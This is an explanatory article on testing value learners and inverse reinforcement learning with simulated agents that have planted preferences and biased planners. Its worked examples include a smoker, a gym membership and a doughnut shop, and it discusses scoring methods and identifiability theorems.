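# Simulated agents built from philosophical hard cases as tests for value learners

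## Why test a value learner on simulated people?

A value learner is an algorithm that works out what someone wants from what they do. A social network uses one when it chooses which posts to show a person today based on the posts they opened last month. Any such algorithm needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The usual assumption, that people mostly choose what they want, fails for some people. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. An algorithm could predict every cigarette this person smokes without learning what they value.

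Most smokers seem to be in roughly this position. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report on 2022 survey data, estimated that 67.7% of the country's 28.8 million adult smokers wanted to quit. About half had tried, and 8.8% had succeeded. Someone could reply that people's smoking is better evidence of what they want than their answers to an interviewer.

Philosophy and economics have many hard cases in which what a person does seems to differ from what the person wants. Since about 2015, researchers have been rebuilding some of them as test environments, which are simulated worlds containing a simulated agent. The designer sets the agent's values beforehand (the planted values), lets the agent act, gives the record of its behaviour to a value learner, and compares the values the learner infers with the planted ones.

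### The basic terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a world as a list of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. For the smoker at home in the evening, the states might be "craving" and "calm", the actions might be "light a cigarette" and "go for a walk", and a walk might turn craving into calm seven times in ten.

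A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Say a cigarette brings +2 in pleasure tonight and −3 in harm later, while the walk counts as 0. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly with probabilities. For example, the agent might light a cigarette on nine out of ten evenings when it has a craving. A camera in the living room could record the behavior that the policy produces, but not the reward function.

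The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) puts all of a person's rationality and biases into the planner. A far-sighted planner would count the smoker's later −3 in full, while a short-sighted one might count only a third of it.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In an example from the textbook chapter *Social cognition*, Rue is offered a peach, an orange and an apple, and takes the peach. Most people would guess that she likes peaches best, but only because they assume she is acting more or less rationally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built that assumption into the problem by defining it as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour.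 They noted that even then, many reward functions fit the same policy.

Mindermann and Armstrong point out that a reward function is more useful than a policy to copy when a machine has to do better than the person it learned from, or has to work somewhere new. A machine that copied the smoker's policy would copy the smoking too, or at least help the smoker to smoke.

Since nobody behaves optimally, most later work allows for error. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

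P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The constant β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. If one café is worth 1 unit more than another, a person choosing between them picks at random when β = 0, picks the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1, and about 99% of the time when β = 5. For any fixed β above 0, mistakes are common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart, which seems like how people choose when they are thinking reasonably well.

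The assumption is still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes, the usual method models the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as a logistic function of β times the difference in reward. It holds β fixed for every person and comparison, and so treats people's errors as uniform noise.

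With noise of this kind, the option that the agent chooses more than half the time always has the higher reward, whatever positive value β takes. This matters a great deal for the smoker, because the learner cannot recognize an error that most people make most of the time and has to record it as something they want.

Suppose the smoker lights up on 90% of evenings. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 2.2 will infer that a cigarette is worth 1 unit more than a walk, because that difference produces the observed 90%. With the same β, the short-sighted planner also lights up on 90% of evenings under the earlier reward function, +2 tonight and −3 later, on which a cigarette is worth 1 unit *less* than a walk. This planner counts only a third of the later harm, so it scores the cigarette at 2 − 1 = +1. The two accounts make identical forecasts for every evening of this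 kind but differ on whether the smoker wants to smoke. If the second account is true, the learner suffers from misspecification, meaning that it assumes a planner the agent does not have, and more evenings of data would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

An experimenter could separate the two accounts by offering the smoker, in the morning, a box that locks the cigarettes away until the next day. The pleasure and the harm then both lie in the future, so a smoker with the short-sighted planner discounts both alike and tends to take the box. A smoker who simply likes smoking tends to refuse it. But this test helps only because there are just two candidate planners. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that without assumptions about the planner, no amount of behaviour can determine the reward function.

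### Why real people cannot supply the answer key

It is hard to test whether a value learner copes with real smokers. Once researchers have recruited some, it is easy enough to record what they do and run the learner on the record, but nobody knows how to check its answer.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for testing a value learner on simulated people. First, an experimenter cannot choose which bias a real person has. People have a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists have yet to discover, so an experimenter cannot recruit a group of subjects who are short-sighted but otherwise perfectly rational. Second, the experimenter has no independent access to anyone's reward function. Chan and colleagues imagine collecting examples of volunteers' behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it. Any reward function inferred from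 what the volunteers did or reported would depend on a theory of how biases affect doing and reporting. If that theory were wrong, a learner built on the same theory would pass the test, and everyone involved would stay mistaken about what the volunteers wanted.

The smokers in the American survey show the difficulty. A smoker who says "I want to quit" may be reporting a settled wish, a wish that lasts only as long as the interview, or a sense of what one ought to tell a health survey. An experimenter who takes the statement as the right answer has already assumed that the wish is settled.

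This problem doesn't arise for some biases, because logic determines the right answer. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A researcher can mark that answer wrong without knowing what the subject wants, but there is no such outside standard for the cigarette.

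Simulation removes both of Chan and colleagues' obstacles. They choose a reward function and a planner with one bias of a set strength, then let the resulting agent act. A learner uses the agent's behaviour to assign probabilities to the candidate reward functions, and its score depends on how much probability it gives to the true one. Their smallest worlds have ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions, so a blind guess would be right one time in 64. They can also rerun the same world with the same reward function and change only the bias, which no study of real smokers could do. Because they knew the true reward function, they could show that treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy can leave a learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess.

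Simulated people also make testing faster. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for algorithms that learn a task from a teacher's choices between pairs of short clips. Lee and colleagues too say that they lack access to a real person's reward function, and they add that human input is too slow for testing one candidate algorithm after another. So they simulated the teachers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another puts more weight on the end of a clip than on its beginning. Each differs from the perfect teacher in only one way, so that the effect of that difference can be seen separately. Lee and colleagues concede that perhaps no single one of these teachers matches a real person.

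*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) continues the practice, testing a method for teaching simulated agents useful skills against three flawed teachers: one who makes mistakes, one who is "myopic" and one who is "amnesic". In B-Pref, the myopic teacher gives the end of a clip more weight. In the 2026 paper, the myopic teacher gives it less, and the amnesic teacher gives it more. There is a case for both usages, and the discrepancy doesn't harm either experiment. But it is a warning about the whole method, because knowing exactly which numbers went into a simulated agent doesn't help a designer decide whether they represent the human failing they are named after.

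### Where the approach came from

The simulated agents grew out of Evans's MIT doctoral thesis in philosophy and linguistics, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015). Evans set out to learn the preferences of people who hold false beliefs or whose plans are inconsistent over time, and represented such people as short computer programs. The 2016 paper with Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed the idea in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, which is used to describe random processes and infer their causes from their results.

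The agent in that paper consists of two functions that call each other. One picks an action using the Boltzmann rule, which favours actions with high expected utility. The other calculates expected utility by simulating what will happen next, which requires calling the first to predict what the agent will do. The programmer can add a bias with a small edit, such as making the agent impatient by multiplying each utility by a factor that shrinks with delay. The language's general inference routine then works backwards from observed actions to probable wants, beliefs and biases. This approach takes little code, and the same code can serve as both the simulated person and the learner's theory of that person. Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan later wrote an online book about building such agents. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group where Evans worked,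 announced it as a guide to richer models of human planning, with code that readers can edit and run in a browser.

In the 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues judged their program mainly by whether its explanations agreed with those of human volunteers who saw the same scenes, rather than by whether it recovered planted values. They assumed that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations. They ended the paper by calling for a different standard.

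*Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, came closer to the idea of a test. A writer using the name orthonormal published it on 15 May 2017 and described it as a half-formed idea from discussions within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. orthonormal argues that a method of value learning might succeed with an idealised rational agent but fail reliably with a more realistic one, so it would be useful to test methods on toy models of human psychology. The post sketches one such model, a mind made of three voters who sometimes deadlock. orthonormal spends the second half of the post acknowledging that a human brain is much messier than this model.

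The hard cases that people have tried to simulate fall into three groups. In a broken plan, a person decides to do one thing and then does another. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues give the example of wanting tonight to get up early, then wanting tomorrow to sleep in. In a false belief, a person acts sensibly on wrong information, such as by walking across town to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. In a compulsion, a person repeatedly does something while wishing to be free of the urge to do it, as the smoker does on at least one reading.

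All the work on these environments raises two questions: what passing a test proves, and what is lost in turning a philosophical case into a simulation. A learner that recovers the simulated agent's values has correctly accounted for a planner that somebody wrote, perhaps the same planner the learner's designers had in mind. Showing that it could also infer an actual smoker's values takes a further argument. The second question arises because philosophers can disagree about whether the smoker really wants to quit, wants both to quit and to smoke, or has no settled wish, while the designer of a test environment has to specify the smoker's preferences numerically.

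## How is a hard case turned into an environment with a known answer?

Designers of test environments mostly follow the same steps:

1. Choose a world, by listing its states, the available actions and where each action leads.
2. Plant a reward function.
3. Choose a flawed planner, and set how strong the flaw is.
4. Let the planner turn the reward function into a policy, and record what the agent does.
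5. Hide the reward function.
6. Run the value learner on the record.
7. Score the learner's answer against the planted reward function.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a map with 24 places to visit, four of each of six kinds. Each simulated pedestrian has fixed probabilities of wanting each kind of place, which serve as a reward function. The flaw is that a pedestrian may believe some places are closed when all 24 are open. On each outing, the pedestrian picks a kind of place, picks one of that kind that they believe is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route.

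The learner, a neural network, is given the planted preferences and beliefs during training, but in the test it gets only ten past walks, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. From these it has to infer what the pedestrian likes and which places they think are closed. For example, someone who has stopped going to a place they used to visit often may think it has shut. Real movement data have no labels for beliefs or desires, so Doering and colleagues could check such answers only in simulation.

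The world must include situations where the flaw changes what the agent does. An agent that plans only three steps ahead will behave perfectly if everything worth having is within three steps. Evans and colleagues drew their neighbourhood by hand, so that the shortest way to a vegetarian café runs past a doughnut shop. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) instead uses randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares and steps that sometimes slip sideways. Random generation keeps the designer from picking layouts that happen to suit a favourite learner, but the flaw may make little difference in many of the resulting worlds.

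The designer also has to decide whether a behavior reflects a want or a flaw. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe a person who always walks to the grocery through a park, although another route takes the same time. They class this as a systematic bias, and their learner's job is to name the destination. But the person might enjoy the trees, and a designer could equally have assigned a small reward to the park. The walks would look the same, but a learner that named only the grocery would then be only partly right.

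Running more than one learner on the same record of behaviour helps to show why a learner fails. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compares three. The default learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, the fitted learner first estimates β from behaviour whose reward it knows, and the oracle has the agent's true planner. An experimenter needs the oracle to tell a bad learner from an uninformative agent, because it shows how much any learner could have inferred from the behaviour.

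### Flawed planners, made one change at a time

Chan and colleagues made their planners by altering the Bellman update, the standard calculation for planning in an MDP:

new V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × old V(s′) ]

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. For each action a, the calculation takes every possible next state s′, adds the reward r for reaching it to its discounted value, and weights the result by the probability P. It sums these weighted results and keeps the total for the best action. The discount factor γ is 0.99 in these experiments, so it shrinks later rewards only slightly. The calculation starts with every V at zero and repeats until the values barely change, with each repetition including rewards one step further ahead.

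To make the agent noisy, Chan and colleagues replace the maximum with an average that leans towards the better actions. If the actions are worth x₁, x₂ and so on, the average is

Σ xᵢ exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxᵢ)

and the agent then picks its actions by the Boltzmann rule. This stands for careless slips. The agent also allows for its own future slips when it plans. Facing options worth 1 and 0 with β = 1, it values the choice at 0.73 instead of 1.

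The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's power over chance events. For this they change the probabilities the agent plans with, raising each to a power n and rescaling so that they add up to one:

P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

With n = 3, someone considering a shortcut that works 80% of the time will plan as if it worked 98% of the time. But the formula doesn't always produce the illusion of control it is named after. It inflates the probability of whatever is already likely, so with n = 2, someone with a 1% chance of winning a lottery will plan as if the chance were 0.01%. People with an illusion of control presumably don't lower their estimate of winning.

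Optimism also distorts the probabilities, but according to how good each outcome is:

P(s′ | s, a) × exp( ω × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × old V(s′) ] ), rescaled to add up to one

An agent tossing a fair coin for a prize of 1 or nothing thinks it has an 88% chance of winning if ω = 2, but only a 12% chance if ω = −2, which makes it a pessimist.

For loss aversion, the change is to the reward. The agent plans with f(r) in place of r, where

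f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains, and −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

A larger c gives losses more weight. With c = 2, the agent refuses a coin toss that would win it 100 or lose it 10, because it values the gain at 4.6 and the loss at −4.8. The logarithm causes a second failing, insensitivity to scope, because the agent values winning 100 less than twice as much as winning 10.

People who look back on an experience sometimes seem to care about its most intense moment and to ignore how long it lasted. Chan and colleagues model this peak-only valuation by changing the sum of present and future reward. In the form Ghosal and colleagues give, the part in square brackets becomes

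max( r(s, a, s′), (1 − α) × r(s, a, s′) + α × old V(s′) )

At α = 1 the agent maximizes only the highest single reward it will ever receive, so it would choose one evening worth 4 over ten evenings worth 3 each. At α = 0 it chooses whatever gives the largest immediate reward.

To model a short-sighted agent, the designer can use the same formula but stop the calculation after h repetitions. The agent then gives full weight to rewards within h steps and none to later ones. A lower γ also models short-sightedness, but it reduces the weight of future rewards gradually instead of cutting them off. Chan and colleagues also include hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

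Several of these flaws vanish at certain parameter settings (a very large β or h, n = 1, or ω = 0), so an experimenter can start with an ordinary agent and increase the flaw gradually. The loss-averse planner has no such setting because the logarithm remains for every value of c.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies a kind of flaw this catalogue doesn't cover, in what an agent attends to. For example, a driver who fails to notice a cyclist may still plan well around everything else. The paper's method infers what an agent attends to from what it does, and is tested on simulated drivers in traffic scenes taken from real roads.

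### Scoring the answer

Chan and colleagues score a learner by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner ends up giving to the planted reward function (its posterior probability). Certainty in the right answer scores 0, a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a probability of 1% scores 4.6. A learner that rules out the right answer gets an infinite score. Their smallest worlds have 64 candidate reward functions, so a learner that ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 as equally likely would score 4.16. A learner with a higher score has done worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

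Log loss requires a learner that gives probabilities, but many learners return a single reward function. Shah and colleagues compute the best policy for the inferred rewards, measure how much of the planted reward it would earn, and divide by the most that any policy could earn. They leave the agent's flaw out of this policy so that it doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes. Lee and colleagues use a similar ratio, but divide by what an algorithm earns when it trains directly on the true reward.

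Regret makes the same comparison by subtracting the reward earned from the best achievable reward. If the learner is still unsure which reward function is right, Ghosal and colleagues have it plan with the probability-weighted average of the candidates. Both measures depend on how well the learner plans, so a poor score may come from a planning failure rather than a wrong inference.

Subtracting the inferred rewards from the planted ones is a misleading way to compare them, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. Suppose the designer has planted a value of +0.01 for a cigarette and 0 for a walk. A learner that answers −0.01 and 0 is very close numerically but would give exactly the wrong advice, while one that answers +100 and 0 is far off numerically but would always give the right advice. Their measure first removes differences that can't affect which policy is better,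 such as scale, and then takes a distance. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small regret even in the worst case.

Accuracy at predicting the agent's actions is the easiest score to compute and the only one of these that needs no planted reward. But it can be a badly misleading measure of how useful the inferred rewards are for planning. Shah and colleagues tested how well their learners predicted an optimal agent's moves after the walls of its grid had shifted. One learner, which had inferred the planner and the rewards together from scratch, predicted 72% of the moves, but planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the achievable reward. Another learner, which used an exact planning calculation, predicted 26% of the moves, and planning with its inferred rewards earned 98%.

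Part of the explanation is that many squares have several equally good moves, so a learner can know exactly where the agent is going and still guess the wrong step. The learner that started from scratch had a more serious problem, because an agent seeking a reward moves the same way as one trying to minimise the opposite reward, and the moves don't favour the first description over the second.

### A worked example

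Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, with a reward worth 1 a single step to its left and another reward five steps to its right. The far reward is worth either 0 or 4, and the learner initially assigns each value a probability of one half. The agent can take only one reward, and there is no discounting or penalty for walking. The designer has set the far reward to 4 and the agent's horizon to three steps.

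After one round of the Bellman update, the far reward of 4 affects the value of only the square next to it. After three rounds, it affects squares up to three away. The agent is five squares away and still calculates that there is no reward to its right, so it goes left and collects the 1.

One learner assumes that the agent is fully rational. It infers that the far reward is worth 0, because a rational agent would not take 1 when it could have 4. This rules out the true value, so the learner's log loss is infinite. If it then has to fetch a reward for the agent, it also goes left and earns 1 instead of 4, a regret of 3.

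Another learner has the right model of the agent's planner. It works out that the agent would have gone left whatever the far reward was worth, so it learns nothing from watching. Its probability stays at one half, for a log loss of 0.69. It expects the far reward to be worth 2, which is more than 1, so it goes right and earns 4. A learner that had never watched the agent would have done the same, and so would have done better than one that drew the wrong inference.

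Allowing for noise reduces the error but doesn't remove it. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational choice between the two rewards with β = 1 gives the true value a probability of 6%, for a log loss of 2.80. If the agent makes the same choice ten times, the log loss rises to about 27. Measuring predictive accuracy would not detect this error, because the rational-agent learner and the learner with the right planner both always correctly predict that the agent will go left.

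The example simplifies one from Chan and colleagues, in which a short-sighted agent on a small grid heads for the only reward it can see. A Boltzmann learner infers that the unseen reward can't be much better. How much reward the learner loses through this mistake depends on the probabilities it starts with. If it had begun with a 10% chance that the far reward was worth 4, that reward's average value would have been 0.4. Even the learner with the right planner would then have gone left and earned 1 of 4, and the two learners would have differed only in log loss.

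### Matched pairs

If the designer had planted 0 instead of 4, the agent would still have gone left, and the learner that assumes rationality would have been exactly right.

| Planted value of far reward | Learner | Log loss | Reward earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Assumes full rationality | Infinite | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Has the right planner | 0.69 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 0 | Assumes full rationality | 0 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
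| 0 | Has the right planner | 0.69 | 0 of 1 | 1 |

A test with only the agent with the planted 0 would rank the learner with the wrong theory, the one that assumes rationality, first on every measure. Testing both agents reverses the rankings by log loss and by regret, which averages 1.5 for that learner and 0.5 for the other. The average share of achievable reward is still higher for the learner with the wrong theory, at 62.5% against 50%, because losing 1 out of 1 counts as a larger failure than losing 3 out of 4. Anyone who averages percentages over a set of agents should probably report the regret as well.

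Two simulated agents that behave alike in ordinary conditions but have different planted values are a matched pair. The idea goes back at least to Stuart Armstrong's short post *Isomorphic agents with different preferences* (2016), published two years before he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine a reward function. Armstrong asked readers for models of limited agents, with biases, knowledge and preferences, that would act identically in a wide range of circumstances "(but not all)". One reader suggested a spy who works like an ordinary person but sometimes steals information, and another suggested farmers who nurse piglets like children and later eat them.

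A pair is usable as a test because of the exception in brackets. In the corridor, the designer can move the far reward two steps closer, to the edge of the agent's horizon. The agent with the planted 4 now goes right, and the agent with the planted 0 still goes left. A good learner should stay uncertain while the two agents behave alike and favor the true value once their behavior differs. The Boltzmann learner with β = 1 fails at both stages. It is too confident after the first choice, and after seeing the agent walk to the far reward once, it still gives the true value a probability of only 19%.

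The smoker who likes smoking and the short-sighted smoker are a similar pair, distinguished by how they respond to the morning offer of a locked box. They differ in their planners as well as their values, so the learner has to infer both, which is closer to the problem of understanding a real smoker by watching them.

A learner can pass an unpaired test because it has a fixed bias that happens to match the answer. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) found this in some widely used programs. It presents a set of small diagnostic tasks, each meant to test only one ability. In two of them, an agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the right policy is to keep going in the first and stop in the second. Of three programs meant to implement the same popular imitation algorithm,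 two matched the expert when steps earned +1 and did worse than random when they earned −1. The third had the opposite pattern. Many such programs wrongly treat the end of an episode as worth zero, which can bias them towards stopping or continuing regardless of what the expert did.

The experts in those two tasks behave differently, so they aren't a matched pair in Armstrong's sense, but they defeat a fixed leaning in the same way. Shah and colleagues' random grids offered less protection. When the agents' choices weren't noisy, a learner that assumed an optimal agent did about as well on two kinds of temptation-prone agent as on a truly optimal one. Shah and colleagues suspect that the tempted agents usually reached the best square eventually, and that the learner only had to identify this square to score well. A matched pair would have needed a second agent that ended up on the same square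 without valuing it most.

Researchers who try to predict artificial agents face the same difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an agent's behaviour in a new environment can be predicted from its past behaviour alone. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that two goals may produce the same behaviour throughout an agent's training and different behaviour afterwards. A designer of matched pairs creates that situation on purpose, but knows which goal the agent actually has.

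Some pairs of agents act identically in every environment a designer could build. Chan and colleagues note that their loss-averse planner is equivalent to an ordinary planner with the reward f(r), so a loss-averse agent that wants r acts exactly like an unbiased agent that wants f(r). The designer can plant either reward function and score learners against it, but the scores will reflect only which of the two each learner assumed at the start. Before using a pair, the designer should therefore check that the two agents act differently in at least one condition.

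## Can a learner see what an agent wants when it abandons its own plans?

People often drop a plan without having learned anything that would justify it. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100. This person is time-inconsistent, meaning their preference between two dated rewards changes merely because time passes.

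Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal. It multiplies the value of a reward d days away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1, the $110 tomorrow counts as 55 and loses to the 100 available today. Seen from a month ahead, the $100 counts as 3.23 and the $110 as 3.44. The preference flips when the $100 is nine days away.

Exponential discounting, the kind in the Bellman update, multiplies value by the same factor γ for each day of delay. The ratio between the two offers' discounted values therefore stays the same however far off they are, so the preference never flips. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites a 1955 proof that no other kind of discounting has this property in general.

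### One gym and three planners

Skalse and Abate's main example is set in a gym. A person at the front desk can buy a membership (reward −1) or go home (0). After buying one, the person can exercise (−16) or go home (0). Exercising leads to a third step, enjoying the benefits (+30). A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value.

From the front desk, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the exercise is immediate and counts for the full −16, while the benefits count for 30/2. The rest of the plan is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

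This person's choices depend on the rewards, the discounting, and how the person plans. Skalse and Abate define three ways of planning. A naive agent makes the best plan by its present preferences, takes the first step, and then plans again, without foreseeing that its preferences will shift. A sophisticated agent foresees the shift and chooses the best step given what it will do later. A resolute agent keeps acting on the preferences it had at the start.

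| Planner | At the desk | With the card in hand | Value seen from the desk | Sum without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Never gets this far | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 | 13 |

All three agents have the same planted values, but a learner that assumes a consistent agent will misread two of them. It can explain the naive agent's behaviour only by supposing the agent likes owning a membership card, since a consistent agent that disliked paying and never meant to exercise would not have bought one. It will conclude that the sophisticated agent doesn't find exercise worth the trouble. Most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting, under which the three definitions coincide, so the question of which to use doesn't arise.

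When the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 adds noise to the agents' choices, the naive agent buys the card 73% of the time and the sophisticated agent 27%. Once they have the card, both exercise 27% of the time, so a learner that watched only agents that were already members could never tell the two apart.

### An agent that predicts itself

The program by Evans and colleagues, with its two functions that call each other, can represent both naive and sophisticated agents. This is its expected utility for action a in state s, when the agent is thinking about a moment d steps from now:

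EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the planted utility. The average covers the states s′ that might come next and the actions a′ that the agent expects to take there. The other function is the Boltzmann rule, with α in the role of β:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp( α × EU(s, a, d) )

When the agent acts, d is 0. The two kinds of agent differ only in how they predict their own next action. The naive agent draws a′ from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as if its later self would still judge outcomes by their distance from today. The sophisticated agent draws a′ from P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how it will actually choose.

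At the gym desk, a naive agent with little noise imagines holding the card and calculates that exercise will be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so it expects to exercise. A sophisticated agent gets −16 + 30/2 = −1 and expects to go home. Both then judge the predicted outcome by today's preferences. Evans and colleagues have no resolute agent, but a programmer could make one from the naive code by letting d keep increasing from the start instead of resetting it to 0 at each step.

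To work back from behaviour, the learner considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, discount rate k, noise level α, beliefs about the world, and type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). For each one it computes

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

The starting probabilities P(agent) are uniform over a limited range for each property. The program divides the ranges into a grid and checks every combination. It infers the properties jointly because a guess about one depends on the others. For example, an agent that eats a doughnut on the way to a salad might like doughnuts a lot, have a high k or make very noisy choices.

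### The doughnut shop and the café

Evans and colleagues drew a neighbourhood by hand, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops of the same chain. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a restaurant can be both tempting and regrettable. Alice, a naive agent, sets out by the shortest route to the café but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

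In a made-up example, k = 1, a doughnut is worth +10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and a meal at the café is worth +3 on arrival and +3 a step later. The café lies two steps beyond the doughnut shop. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 10/6 − 10/7 = 0.24 and the café 3/8 + 3/9 = 0.71, so Alice heads for the café. One step before the shop, the doughnut is worth 1.67 and the café 1.35, so she stops for the doughnut. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 0 in total and the café 6. A detour of four extra steps would reduce the café's value at the outset to 0.48, which is still more than the 0.24 for the doughnut that Beth knows she would otherwise eat.

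Alice's route is informative because it makes no sense for a consistent agent with either preference. If she had wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to the first shop, which was nearer, and if she had wanted the café most throughout, she would have reached it. If the learner assumes that Alice knows what is open, it infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted the doughnut on the way.

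The learner can draw a similar conclusion about Beth. If the café were worth little to her, no discount rate would explain her walk, and if it were worth a great deal relative to k, she could have taken the short route safely. (She might also have gone that way for noodles, not knowing that the noodle shop was closed.)

In the hardest of these examples, the learner sees one agent make three trips. The agent gets a doughnut on two of them and takes Beth's detour to the café on the other. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A learner whose model leaves out time-inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

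The detour outweighs the count because an agent that preferred doughnuts would have had no reason to make it. Still, if the learner started from even odds, a probability of 0.59 means the three trips moved it only to about 1.4 to 1. The figure rises when the learner initially assigns a lower probability to high noise, so the result depends partly on the programmers' assumptions about noise. Human volunteers who saw the same trips leaned the same way, by a slightly smaller margin.

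### Unlimited data from one environment

A learner that sees only three trips might just need more data. Skalse and Abate ask what it could learn from unlimited data. They suppose that it knows the exact probability of every action in every state, as well as the agent's discount function, noise level and way of planning. They also assume an episodic environment, which always ends within a fixed number of steps. Without some such limit, the total discounted reward can be infinite under hyperbolic discounting, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound.

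In Theorems 6 and 7, Skalse and Abate describe exactly what remains unknown for sophisticated and naive agents, respectively. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule reveals only how much better one action is than another in the same state. Its behaviour would be identical under a reward function that shifted the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Skalse and Abate also show that, for any reward function and any choice of such shifts, some reward function produces those shifts, and they construct it by working backwards from the end of the episode. They have no equally exact result for resolute agents, whose choices may depend on how much time has passed.

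A second gym-goer shows how serious this can be.

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes having the card | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both people are naive and discount by 1/(1 + t). At the desk, each values buying the card at 1 and going home at 0. With the card in hand, each values exercising at −1 and going home at 0. Their actions therefore have the same frequencies at any noise level, so even a learner with the right model of both could never tell them apart by watching them. But a patient, consistent planner would have the first person buy the card and exercise, for a total of 13, and the second buy the card and go home, for a total of 1.

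The same thing happens with sophisticated agents if the second person's reward for buying is −1 instead of +1. That person has no interest in gyms, yet behaves exactly like someone who wants to be fit but knows they would never go.

This ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, since every reward function that fits produces the same policy. It matters when the learner tries to remove the bias by working out what a person with these wants would do if they discounted consistently. Theorems 8 and 9 cover this step, where the learner plans with the inferred rewards but uses a different discount function from the agent's. They apply to all three kinds of planner, at any noise levels.

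- Theorem 8 needs only that the two discount functions differ at some delay that can occur. There is then at least one environment in which, for every reward function, another fits the agent's behaviour equally well but leads to a different policy under the new discounting.
- Theorem 9 needs the two functions to differ in how much they discount the very first step. The same conclusion then holds in every episodic environment where the agent has some influence over which state it reaches before the end, which means nearly all of them.

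In both cases, the rival reward function can have a different best policy for a consistent, exponential discounter. So even a learner with the right model and unlimited data from one environment can't in general compute what that discounter would do.

The theorems establish that a rival reward function exists. Some rivals are bizarre, and a sensible learner would consider them very unlikely from the start, but a person who enjoys having a gym card more than using it is not bizarre. Every observation is equally probable whichever of the two gym-goers the learner is watching, so a Bayesian learner will end with the same odds between them as it started with.

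### Would more environments help?

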